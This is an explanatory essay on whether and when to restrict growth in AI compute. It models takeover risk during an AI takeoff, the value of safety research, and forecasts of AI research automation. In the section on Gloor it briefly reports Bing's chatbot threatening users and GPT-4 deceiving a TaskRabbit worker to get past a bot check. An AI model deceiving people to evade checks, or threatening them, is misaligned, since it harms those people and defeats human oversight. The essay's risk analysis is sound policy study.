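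Others refuse to put weights on the candidate values of p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists such imprecise probabilities among the four main challenges to expected utility theory. Under one rule for handling them, which *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* calls maximality, a person prefers one option to another only if it does better under every distribution they take seriously. With B at 10 and L at 5, restricting is better when p is above 33 percent and worse when it is below. The formula therefore doesn't settle the choice for someone whose range runs from 10 to 50 percent, who could permissibly choose either option.

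### When the probability and the stakes are linked

Averaging p can also mislead someone who uses ordinary expected value if B or L varies with p. Suppose a person gives equal weight to two models of AI progress. In the short-timelines model, p is 50 percent and B is 16. In the long-timelines model, p is 10 percent and B is 4. L is 5 in both.

The expected gain is 8 in the short-timelines model and 0.4 in the long-timelines model, for an average of 4.2. That exceeds the loss of 3.5, so the person should support the restriction. Multiplying the average p of 30 percent by the average B of 10 again gives an expected gain of 3, which would wrongly imply that the restriction is a mistake.

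The error comes from averaging B across the models as if an early world were equally likely in each. An early world is five times as likely in the short-timelines model, so that model should get five-sixths of the weight. This raises B to 14 and the break-even confidence to 74 percent, just above the person's 70 percent confidence in a late world.

There are good reasons to expect such links. Davidson found that takeoff tends to be faster when full automation is easier to reach, so evidence that TAI will arrive early is also evidence that people will have less time to respond. That probably makes early TAI more dangerous and means a restriction could prevent more harm. But it could also mean that the restriction comes too late to achieve much. If B were 4 in the short-timelines model and 16 in the long one, the expected gain would be only 1.8, and restricting would be clearly wrong.

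L can also change with p. Anyone who thinks compute drives most AI progress has reason to expect TAI during the ramp-up, to think a cap would delay it, and to fear a surge once the cap ends, so it would be inconsistent to change one of the three numbers without changing the others.

### Does the same reduction in risk matter more if TAI comes soon?

B should get extra weight if efforts to make AI safer matter most when TAI is near. People often assume they do, because the danger is greater and fewer people are working on it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, questions this. It compares how much good a given effort would do, which it calls leverage, in worlds where AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, leaving aside how likely each date is.

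The method divides that good into two parts. Lowering the chance of an AI takeover is worth the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover. Improving that future is worth the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover. Preventing a takeover is therefore worth less if the surviving society would probably become a dictatorship.

Taylor and MacAskill give no figures for takeover risk at each date, but they argue that it is probably lower on longer timelines, since safety researchers would have more money and knowledge, and takeoff would probably be slower. A slower takeoff would help because many safety plans use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones, which works badly if the stronger ones improve too fast. Their best counterargument is that today's models may be unusually safe because they learn about human values from human writing,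 which a later kind of AI might not do.

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the value of a future without a takeover, on a scale where a takeover scores 0 and the best achievable future scores 1. For each of four kinds of failure, they estimated the probability that humanity avoids it, given that it has avoided the previous ones. The value is the product of the four probabilities. The table lists Taylor's estimate before MacAskill's.

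| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values hold power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or of cooperation between value systems | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

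Extreme concentration of power here means fewer than 20 people controlling nearly all the world's resources. If the United States dominates in 2027, Taylor thinks there is a 22 percent chance of a coup there, falling to 10 percent in 2035 and 7 percent in 2045. Over the same years, Taylor's estimate of the chance that China gains a decisive advantage rises from 10 to 30 to 50 percent, and Taylor expects extreme concentration about half the time if it does. These opposing trends explain much of why 2035 comes out best.

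MacAskill's estimates of the future's value are about a fifth to a third of Taylor's, mostly because he sets a much higher bar for good enough values. They agree more on how the dates compare. Both put the value of the future highest in 2035, which Taylor rates 29 percent above 2027 and MacAskill rates 54 percent above. Taylor's four estimates for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, so the published figure of 0.14 appears to be a slip. Correcting it cuts Taylor's advantage for 2035 over 2045 from 93 percent to about 75 percent but doesn't change the order.

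In Forethought's view, some people may do more good by focusing on a year other than 2035. Experienced researchers who can start at once may be able to reduce takeover risk by enough more in a 2027 world to outweigh the lower value of the future there. Funders would probably do more good by focusing nearer 2035, because it's hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two. For work on improving the future after a successful transition, Forethought tentatively favours 2045.

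The same estimates change how much a percentage point of takeover risk should count in B and L. Suppose a restriction would lower takeover risk by 10 points in a 2027 world and raise it by 5 in a late one. If every point counts equally, the break-even confidence is 67 percent. If the late world is 2035, each point in it counts for more than a point in 2027, and the break-even confidence falls to 61 percent on Taylor's figures and 56 percent on MacAskill's. If the late world is 2045, the break-even confidence rises to 73 percent on Taylor's corrected figures and stays at 67 percent on MacAskill's.

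That is enough to change a close decision. In the case with p at 20 percent, q at 30 and r at 50, the restriction had an expected benefit of 2.0 and an expected loss of 1.75. If the three worlds correspond to 2027, 2035 and 2045, Taylor's weights raise the expected loss to about 2.1, and the restriction becomes a mistake. However, the weights apply only to losses that consist of extra takeover risk, not to losses such as a medicine arriving five years late.

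A long restriction might also delay TAI from one of these dates to another. If it delayed TAI from 2027 to 2035 and lowered takeover risk from 50 percent to 30, Taylor's figures would put the gain at 0.7 × 0.27 − 0.5 × 0.21, or 0.084, twice the value of the risk reduction alone. But if TAI would otherwise have come in 2035, a delay to 2045 would lose about 0.09 even with takeover risk unchanged at 20 percent. The break-even confidence in long timelines would then be roughly 48 percent.

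This probably relies too heavily on the estimates. A slow takeoff is more likely in 2035 partly because AI arriving that late would show that it is hard to improve, but a law that delayed AI wouldn't make it harder to improve. Taylor and MacAskill also call many of their inputs "illegible guesses" and say that on another day they might have ranked 2027 highest. They had expected later dates to look better until they considered China's growing influence. Their figures support including the value of the future in the calculation more strongly than they support giving it any particular weight.

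Trevor Levin, in the newsletter Multiplier, favours giving short timelines much more weight. He starts from an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that 15 percent of the important decisions about AI will be made before 2029 and 40 percent after 2036. Levin multiplies the early share by three and divides the late share by three, because early work is more neglected and easier to target. After rescaling, the period before 2029 gets 44 percent of the weight and the period after 2036 gets 13 percent. The multipliers come from an internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and Levin says they may be totally wrong.

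Weights like these can help someone choose a career, but they can't replace p. If B is 10 and L is 5, using 44 percent for p gives an expected gain of 4.4 against a loss of 2.8, while using 15 percent gives 1.5 against 4.25. B already includes any extra good that a restriction does in an early world, so raising p for the same reason would count it twice.

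## How likely is transformative AI before the fast growth in compute ends?

The probability of an early world, p, depends on when spending on compute will stop rising fast and when TAI would arrive if nobody restricted it. Nobody knows either date, and each affects the other, because developers can use the money they earn from better AI to buy more compute, which helps them improve their AI further.

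### When could the ramp-up end?

If OpenAI's forecasts of its computing costs are right, its compute will keep growing at roughly its 2018–2025 rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives this by converting the forecasts, which run to 2030 and were reported by The Information, from dollars into operations. The paper also cites an argument from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, that growth will slow because bigger computing projects have longer lead times. In 2025, a commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* expected the trend in training compute to last only until 2026, when the first one-gigawatt campuses for a single AI company were due to open.

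Estimates of what developers could afford suggest that the fast growth in compute will end later. The largest training runs cost about $500 million, and Cotra's old forecast had spending level off at about $200 billion, 400 times as much. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year. If a dollar buys 40 percent more compute each year, as in the earlier example, spending on the largest run is growing about 3.6-fold a year and would reach $200 billion around the end of 2030. If spending only doubles each year, it would reach that level in the mid-2030s. Even $200 billion is less than 0.2 percent of world GDP, well under the 1 percent or so that Davidson took as the ceiling for compute spending.

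Developers have to raise this money from customers or investors, and both have been generous so far. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. In early November, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest stock market flotation ever. OpenAI's projection dates from before most of this growth, so 2028 may be too early. But the supply of chips and power stations also limits how fast compute can grow, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, still expect the growth of training compute to slow. The ramp-up could therefore plausibly end between 2028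 and the mid-2030s, with some chance that investors pull back sooner.

### From compute to ability

Whitfill and colleagues study how such a slowdown would affect AI's abilities. They measure these abilities by "time horizon", a metric from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. An AI agent's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the agent completes in half of its attempts. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best agents doubled about every seven months.

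In their model, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, AC, where C is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms:

Y = F(AC)

Better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments also need compute, which the model calls E. The speed at which algorithms improve is

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ and β are both positive. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. Progress is faster when researchers have more compute for experiments, and slower when algorithms are already good, because the easy ideas have gone. If E stayed fixed, the growth rate would sink towards zero. If E grows steadily, algorithms settle into steady growth at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

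This makes algorithms depend on compute too, though with a short delay. If training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute, then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent. The growth rates here are logarithmic, so fourfold growth counts as twice as fast as twofold growth. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454, and they cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. Multiplying these out gives 0.89. If research compute grows fourfold a year, the time horizon should double every 6.8 months, which is very close to METR's seven. If research compute only doubles each year, the time horizon should take about 13.6 months to double.

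The forecast depends on γ staying constant as compute grows. To test this, the researchers used two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for each family. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation in 30 data points, after allowing for differences in level between families and benchmarks.

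The line flattened somewhat at the top, perhaps partly because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same text, which left the largest one short of data. After a correction for this, the single slope explained 95 percent of the variation. The researchers don't regard the result as decisive, because it rests on two model families, METR tested the Llama models less carefully than usual, and the Qwen time horizons are estimates from benchmark scores.

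When the researchers put OpenAI's projection into the model, agents that can do one-month tasks with 50 percent reliability arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth has slowed. If the flattening in the test was real, the delays are much longer, and one-week tasks at 50 percent reliability slip by seven years instead of two.

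### Why the ramp-up years carry so much of the probability

Suppose someone thinks TAI will arrive after 0 to 20 more doublings of the time horizon, with every point in this range equally likely. The time horizon doubles twice a year for the three remaining years of the ramp-up. Compute growth then drops to about a quarter of its old rate, as in the earlier hypothetical example, and progress slows in proportion, to one doubling every two years.

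The ramp-up covers six of the 20 doublings, so p is 30 percent, or 10 percentage points per year. The other 14 doublings take 28 years, and the chance that TAI arrives in any given one of those years is only 2.5 percent. Under this model, TAI is four times as likely to arrive in 2028 as in 2038, though a person who looked only at dates might think the two years were about equally likely.

With a three-year ramp-up, p is 30 percent whether or not growth in compute slows afterwards. The slowdown spreads the remaining 70 percent over 28 years instead of seven. Transformative AI therefore arrives later in late worlds, and a restriction adopted today would probably do less harm there. If the ramp-up lasted six years instead of three, p would be 60 percent.

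### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The model assumes that compute, not researchers' work, limits how fast algorithms improve. This rules out what the paper calls a software-only singularity, in which recursive self-improvement keeps speeding up without new chips. Whitfill and colleagues state that their forecast holds only until such a singularity begins.

Adding human researchers to the paper's model barely changes the result. Halving compute growth then reduces the growth of the time horizon by 45 percent instead of 50 percent. But AI could increase the amount of research work far faster than hiring does.

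Growth has already sped up, contrary to the model's assumption of a steady rate. *METR time horizons now 10x year* finds that the time horizon now grows about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a similar change in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when labs started using reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new training method can raise the pace for a few years without any feedback loop. The time-horizon post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute and developers can no longer expand it so quickly.

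The strongest evidence of a feedback loop comes from inside Anthropic, where METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

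Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

If METR is right, AI must be speeding up researchers far more than twofold. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Overall progress comes from software and training compute. If the two normally contribute equally and training compute doesn't speed up, software progress has to triple for overall progress to double. Software progress depends on labour and experiments. If these matter equally and compute for experiments doesn't speed up, tripling software progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times. New ideas also get harder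 to find, so sustaining the faster pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

In Whitfill and colleagues' version with labour, researchers have about two-thirds of the weight in improving algorithms, so a tenfold speedup would matter a great deal. If compute grows fourfold a year and AI makes each researcher ten times as productive over one year, the time horizon would grow at about 1.7 times its normal rate during that year. This estimate is rough because the formula describes steady growth. The boost would last only as long as productivity kept multiplying.

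There are two good objections to METR's reading. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Quadrupling both inputs makes progress four times as fast, but quadrupling labour alone makes it only 2.1 times as fast. Counting the extra compute reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration to less than half. If so, the acceleration would weaken when compute growth slows, which would make the ramp-up years even more dangerous relative to later ones.

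The other objection is that Anthropic's speedup may be one that OpenAI had earlier. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company's pace therefore doubled once, and Anthropic's may simply have doubled later because it adopted the same training method later. If so, the speedup would be a one-time move to a faster steady rate rather than a sign of compounding.

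In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, before any reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

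The sudden drop may have a more ordinary explanation than AI research going seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so when it fixed the problem it could apply two years of human research and a large stock of unused compute all at once. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, but thinks other explanations have to beat it. If it is true, the drop is an example of overhang.

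Much of what makes a model capable also doesn't show up in its loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due mostly to reinforcement learning. Conversely, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader capability indices show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

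Even a modest speedup raises p a lot. In the example with 20 possible doublings, three years at the normal pace gave a p of 30 percent. If progress were 1.4 times as fast, as in METR's estimate with all companies included, p would rise to 42 percent. At twice the normal pace, it would be 60 percent. A full software-only feedback loop could raise p further, but it would also make the end of the ramp-up less important, since progress could stay fast without more compute.

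### What forecasters expect

Forecasters often seem to disagree about dates because they are forecasting different things. The AI Futures Project uses three milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" arrives when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world without AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

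In August the group estimated the date of the automated coder partly from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028. Kokotajlo thought the current uplift could be as low as 1.04, which would move the date only to spring 2030.

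Other methods depend much more on a single guess. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters and criticises the group's earlier model, which had 33. Changing one of those 33, which sets whether the time horizon grows faster than exponentially, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Brendan Halstead, another member of the AI Futures Project, gave probabilities for an automated coder by fixed dates. His results from the model were 70 percent by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered both.

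METR's report on Anthropic then changed the group's view in less than three months. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. The group takes METR's figures to imply a speedup of that size. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) extrapolates from the new evidence in several ways. A straight-line projection of AI's research judgement gives a date of July or September 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. Extrapolating from staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027.

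The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but thinks some people are overreacting. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In November he also came to expect it sooner, mostly because AI had advanced so fast in mathematics. Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated the question on Patel's podcast that month, expects a longer wait.

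| Forecaster (2026) | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel, November | AI that matches the best AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel, November | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
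| METR's simpler model, February | 99% automation of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Halstead, August | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Erdil, November | Intelligence explosion yielding AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The track record favours neither the most excited nor the most sceptical forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress that followed. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitics, were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. The AI Futures Project overestimated it too, since by July 2026 progress on the measures in its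 *AI 2027* scenario had run at about 75 percent of the predicted pace. Its November forecasts also depend heavily on one report whose main evidence is secret. If Tadepalli or nostalgebraist is right, the group has probably shortened its timelines too much.

### Turning a forecast into p

To get p from a forecast, we find the probability that TAI arrives before each date on which the ramp-up could end, then average these probabilities, weighting each by the chance that the ramp-up ends on that date. For example, Halstead's August figures give a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. If an automated coder counted as TAI and the ramp-up were equally likely to end in either month, p would be 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 80%, or 70%.

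Most people wouldn't call an automated coder transformative. Suppose AI better than top experts arrives two years after the automated coder, and an economic transformation as large as the industrial revolution arrives five years after it. For AI better than top experts to arrive by January 2030, the automated coder must then arrive by January 2028. Halstead gives no probability for that date, so suppose it is 30 percent. A straight line between his two published probabilities gives 72 percent for the automated coder arriving by January 2033.

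| What counts as TAI | Arrives by January 2030 | Arrives by January 2035 | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| AI better than top experts | 30% | 72% | 51% |
| Transformed economy | 0% | 60% | 30% |

Two people could therefore agree on every date and still give values of p as different as 30 and 70 percent because they define TAI differently. The right definition depends on the purpose of the restriction. If the aim is to prevent AI from taking control, the important date is when people could no longer change course, which might come soon after AI automates AI research and well before any change shows up in economic growth. The two years in the example may also be too long, since a fast feedback loop could turn automated research into expert-level AI within months.

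The calculation so far treats the two dates as independent. But the ramp-up will probably last longer if AI keeps improving fast, because revenue will pay for more compute, and end sooner if AI disappoints investors. In the middle row, expert-level AI has a 42 percent chance of arriving between 2030 and 2035, and the calculation counts half of that as early. If the ramp-up lasted until 2035 in 80 percent of those cases, p would rise from 51 to 64 percent.

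Current forecasts give an even wider range. If the ramp-up lasts at least until the end of 2027, p is at least 35 to 65 percent for expert-level AI, based on the AI Futures Project's latest figures. The group assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, as the definition of p requires. A forecast that allowed for possible restrictions would underestimate p.

Erdil's two forecasts concern different milestones, but we can get a rough figure by treating the milestones as the same and drawing a straight line from 20 percent at the start of 2029 to 50 percent in 2040. With the same two end dates for the ramp-up, p is about 30 percent.

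## How much safety does extra time buy, and when?

Extra time makes early TAI safer only if researchers use it to learn how to protect people from later systems, and learn fast enough to make up for the danger of waiting. B, the gain from restricting compute in an early world, therefore depends on how productive safety research is and when the extra time comes.

### A model of danger during takeoff

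Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, combines these quantities in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The paper models one AI lab's progress from the automated coder to AI that is better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The lab divides its growing compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability research produces stronger AI models, which then do research faster. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later AI model less dangerous.

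The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Gan measures the danger as a hazard, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened yet. Hazards add up over time. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year makes a total of 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. At any moment,

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

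where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. A lab that moves at half the speed still takes all the same steps to stronger models, so its total step hazard doesn't change, but it spends twice as many months exposed to the state hazard of the models it already has. Slowing down therefore increases the danger unless people learn something useful in the extra time.

The numbers in the model come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. The group supposed "for the sake of example" that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of AI takeover. It also supposed that a cap on each company's risk could lower this to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Gan represents the cap as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff and calculates that, for the pause to have that effect, each month of safety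 research must remove 8.3 percent of all later danger. Gan also assumes that half the danger is state hazard, and that three-quarters of the total danger comes in the last three months.

### What a month's pause is worth

Let A be the total hazard still ahead, m the safety knowledge that researchers gain in a month, and w the monthly hazard of standing still. An extra month of research lowers every later hazard by a fraction of about m, which saves mA. Waiting adds w. The net value of the month is therefore

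v = mA − w

At the start of takeoff, A is 1.386, because 1 − e^(−1.386) is 75 percent. Removing 8.3 percent of later danger means adding 0.086 to S, so m is 0.086. The first models are still weak, so w is only about 0.002. This gives

0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117

Twelve months of pause are worth less than 12 times this amount, because each month's research removes 8.3 percent of what remains, which shrinks each month. The 12 months count as 7.48 effective months and remove 7.48 × 0.117, or 0.875, from the total hazard. That leaves 0.511, which is a 40 percent probability of catastrophe. Gan chose the productivity of research to produce that 40 percent, so the model is more useful for working out what happens when the pause comes later or researchers learn less during it.

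The table applies the model's equations to four starting dates. The last column gives the share of later danger that a month of research would have to remove for a pause to break even.

| Pause starts in month | Hazard removed by a month's research (mA) | Hazard added by waiting (w) | Net value (v) | Break-even productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 | 0.2% |
| 12 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 1.4% |
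| 15 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 4.8% |
| 17 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 | 24% |

The value of a one-month pause turns negative just before month 16, because by then the models are dangerous to keep running and less danger remains for new knowledge to prevent. At the start of takeoff, a pause is worthwhile even if safety research is only one-fortieth as productive as Gan assumes. In month 17, research would have to be about three times as productive as he assumes for a pause to be worthwhile.

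If researchers learn nothing during a pause, m is zero and each month adds w. Just before the end of takeoff, w is about 0.6, so one such month would carry roughly a 45 percent chance of catastrophe. This assumes that development resumes exactly where it stopped, without the extra chips that companies would probably have bought in the meantime.

How companies use their compute during the pause matters nearly as much as when the pause happens. The 40 percent risk is for a pause in which safety research keeps its usual 5 percent of compute. If the lab also gives safety research the 50 percent that normally goes to capabilities, researchers learn 2.16 times as fast and the risk falls to 15 percent. If all the compute goes to customers, as in the simplest pause that the AI Futures Project proposes, researchers learn half as fast as usual, and the formula gives a risk of about 57 percent.

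### What the model implies for B

On these numbers, a year's pause at the start of takeoff gains 35 percentage points. Many people think the danger is much smaller. Gan cites a 2022 forecast by the group Samotsvety, which put the chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates for similar outcomes were 5 to 10 percent. The next table is based on the assumptions that the pause removes the same proportion of the risk whatever its starting level, and that restricting compute in a late world does as much harm as a five-percentage-point increase in catastrophe risk.

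| Risk at full speed | Risk with a year's pause | Gain (B) | Break-even confidence in a late world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 35 points | 88% |
| 25% | 10% | 15 points | 75% |
| 10% | 4% | 6 points | 55% |
| 5% | 2% | 3 points | 38% |

Governments might also get part of the 35-point gain without a pause. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds that a lab could cut the risk from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any capability if it moved some customer compute into safety research, mostly early in takeoff.

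### The case for saving the time until later

Many people who accept that extra time is valuable don't want to pause AI development yet. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that a pause usually does the most good just after developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI) and before they deploy it widely. Before AGI exists, safety researchers can study only weaker systems, and they don't know which design will matter. Once it exists, they can test it in confined settings, raise its abilities slowly and use it to speed up their work.

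Bostrom expects this to produce a "safety windfall". Safety progress would be very fast for a few weeks or months, and still fast for about another year. As researchers ran out of easier problems, it would fall back to roughly its old pace for several years and eventually become very slow. In his model, which considers only people alive today, the best policy is often to pause for a few months or years at this stage. In some cases he would even speed up AI development before this stage, to reach the windfall sooner.

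Suppose, using invented numbers, that deploying AGI without a pause carries a 40 percent risk. Suppose also that a year's pause for research before AGI exists would cut that risk by a tenth, to 36 percent. Once AGI exists, the first three months of research would halve the risk, and later research would remove 30 percent of the remainder per year, so a year's pause at that stage would lower the risk from 40 percent to about 15 percent.

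Researchers can also use a late pause to test whether a system is safe. In another version of Bostrom's model, they run a test each time they cut the risk by another fifth, and the probability that a system fails equals its remaining risk. A system with a 10 percent risk is 4.5 times as likely to pass as one with an 80 percent risk, but only about 1.1 times as likely as one with a 20 percent risk. Such tests can therefore identify very dangerous systems, but they can't certify that a system is safe. They help only if companies are willing to wait when a system fails.

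Bostrom's pause is less attractive if the finished system is dangerous to keep. In the invented example, suppose that holding the system carries a 3 percent risk each month, which research can't reduce. The total risk with a year's pause would then be about 41 percent, slightly higher than with no pause. Bostrom accepts that systems close to AGI might make the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people build biological weapons, and says this favours shorter pauses.

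The AI Futures Project also thinks extra months are worth more late in takeoff. It argues that going too quickly is riskier then, and that smarter AI systems can help with alignment and governance. It criticises its own proposal for fixed compute shares because most of the time they gain comes while AI is still relatively weak.

It conflicts with Gan's baseline partly because the baseline assumes that the danger of a step doesn't depend on how fast developers take it. If a hurried step is more dangerous than a careful one, slowing down late prevents more harm. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends when takeoff does. If the final systems stay dangerous afterwards, knowledge gained at the last moment is still useful.

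These assumptions greatly affect how much the nine-month lag on models used for AI research helps, since it slows progress most near the end of takeoff. Gan tests a longer lag, set to delay development by up to a year. It lowers catastrophe risk by only 7 points in the baseline, but by 30 if the danger from operating the final systems continues. Compute shares that use up the same year lower the risk by 59 points in the baseline and 64 if the danger continues, though partly because they also give safety research five times its usual share.

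### Would anyone recognise the right moment?

Gloor discusses an older version of the argument for waiting, in which alignment research becomes far more valuable during a later "crunch time". He uses AI safety writer Zach Stein-Perlman's description of that period, when people would understand the strategic situation, governments would be open to action, and models would be almost scary. In this version, a delay before crunch time would lose much of its value.

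Gloor's main reply is that the argument works only if people notice when crunch time begins, and in May 2023 he thought it might already have begun. ChatGPT had made politicians willing to listen, and he worried that they would become less willing. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened some users, and GPT-4 had deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit into helping it pass a test meant to keep bots out. Researchers also understood much more about the likely route to TAI than they had a few years before. They would understand more later, but he saw no reason to expect a moment when everything became clear, and some uncertainties might last until it was too late to act.

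More than three years later, his suggestion that crunch time had arrived looks premature. A one-year pause in 2023 would have given researchers another year with GPT-4, which is much weaker than the systems they can study today. His point about recognising the moment has held up better. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin at roughly the automated coder, a fairly clear marker, but it warns that by the time everyone agrees this milestone has passed, AI may have reached more dangerous milestones or the government may have changed its mind.

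Gloor also points out that a compute limit wouldn't freeze knowledge. Researchers would keep learning about AI under it, only more slowly.

He does accept one reason for waiting. The best time to slow down might be once alignment researchers are making real headway, because a few extra months could then decide the outcome. He suggested asking these researchers how much they benefit from the most powerful models. He guessed that most would expect better models to help their work, but few would think it was too early for extra time to be useful.

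### When waiting wins

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* compares 12-month pauses that start at different points in takeoff. In each case, the lab moves its capability-research compute into safety research during the pause, then resumes its original path a year behind schedule. Starting the pause later could be better because stronger models might make safety research more productive, and because knowledge gained from weak models might not apply to strong ones.

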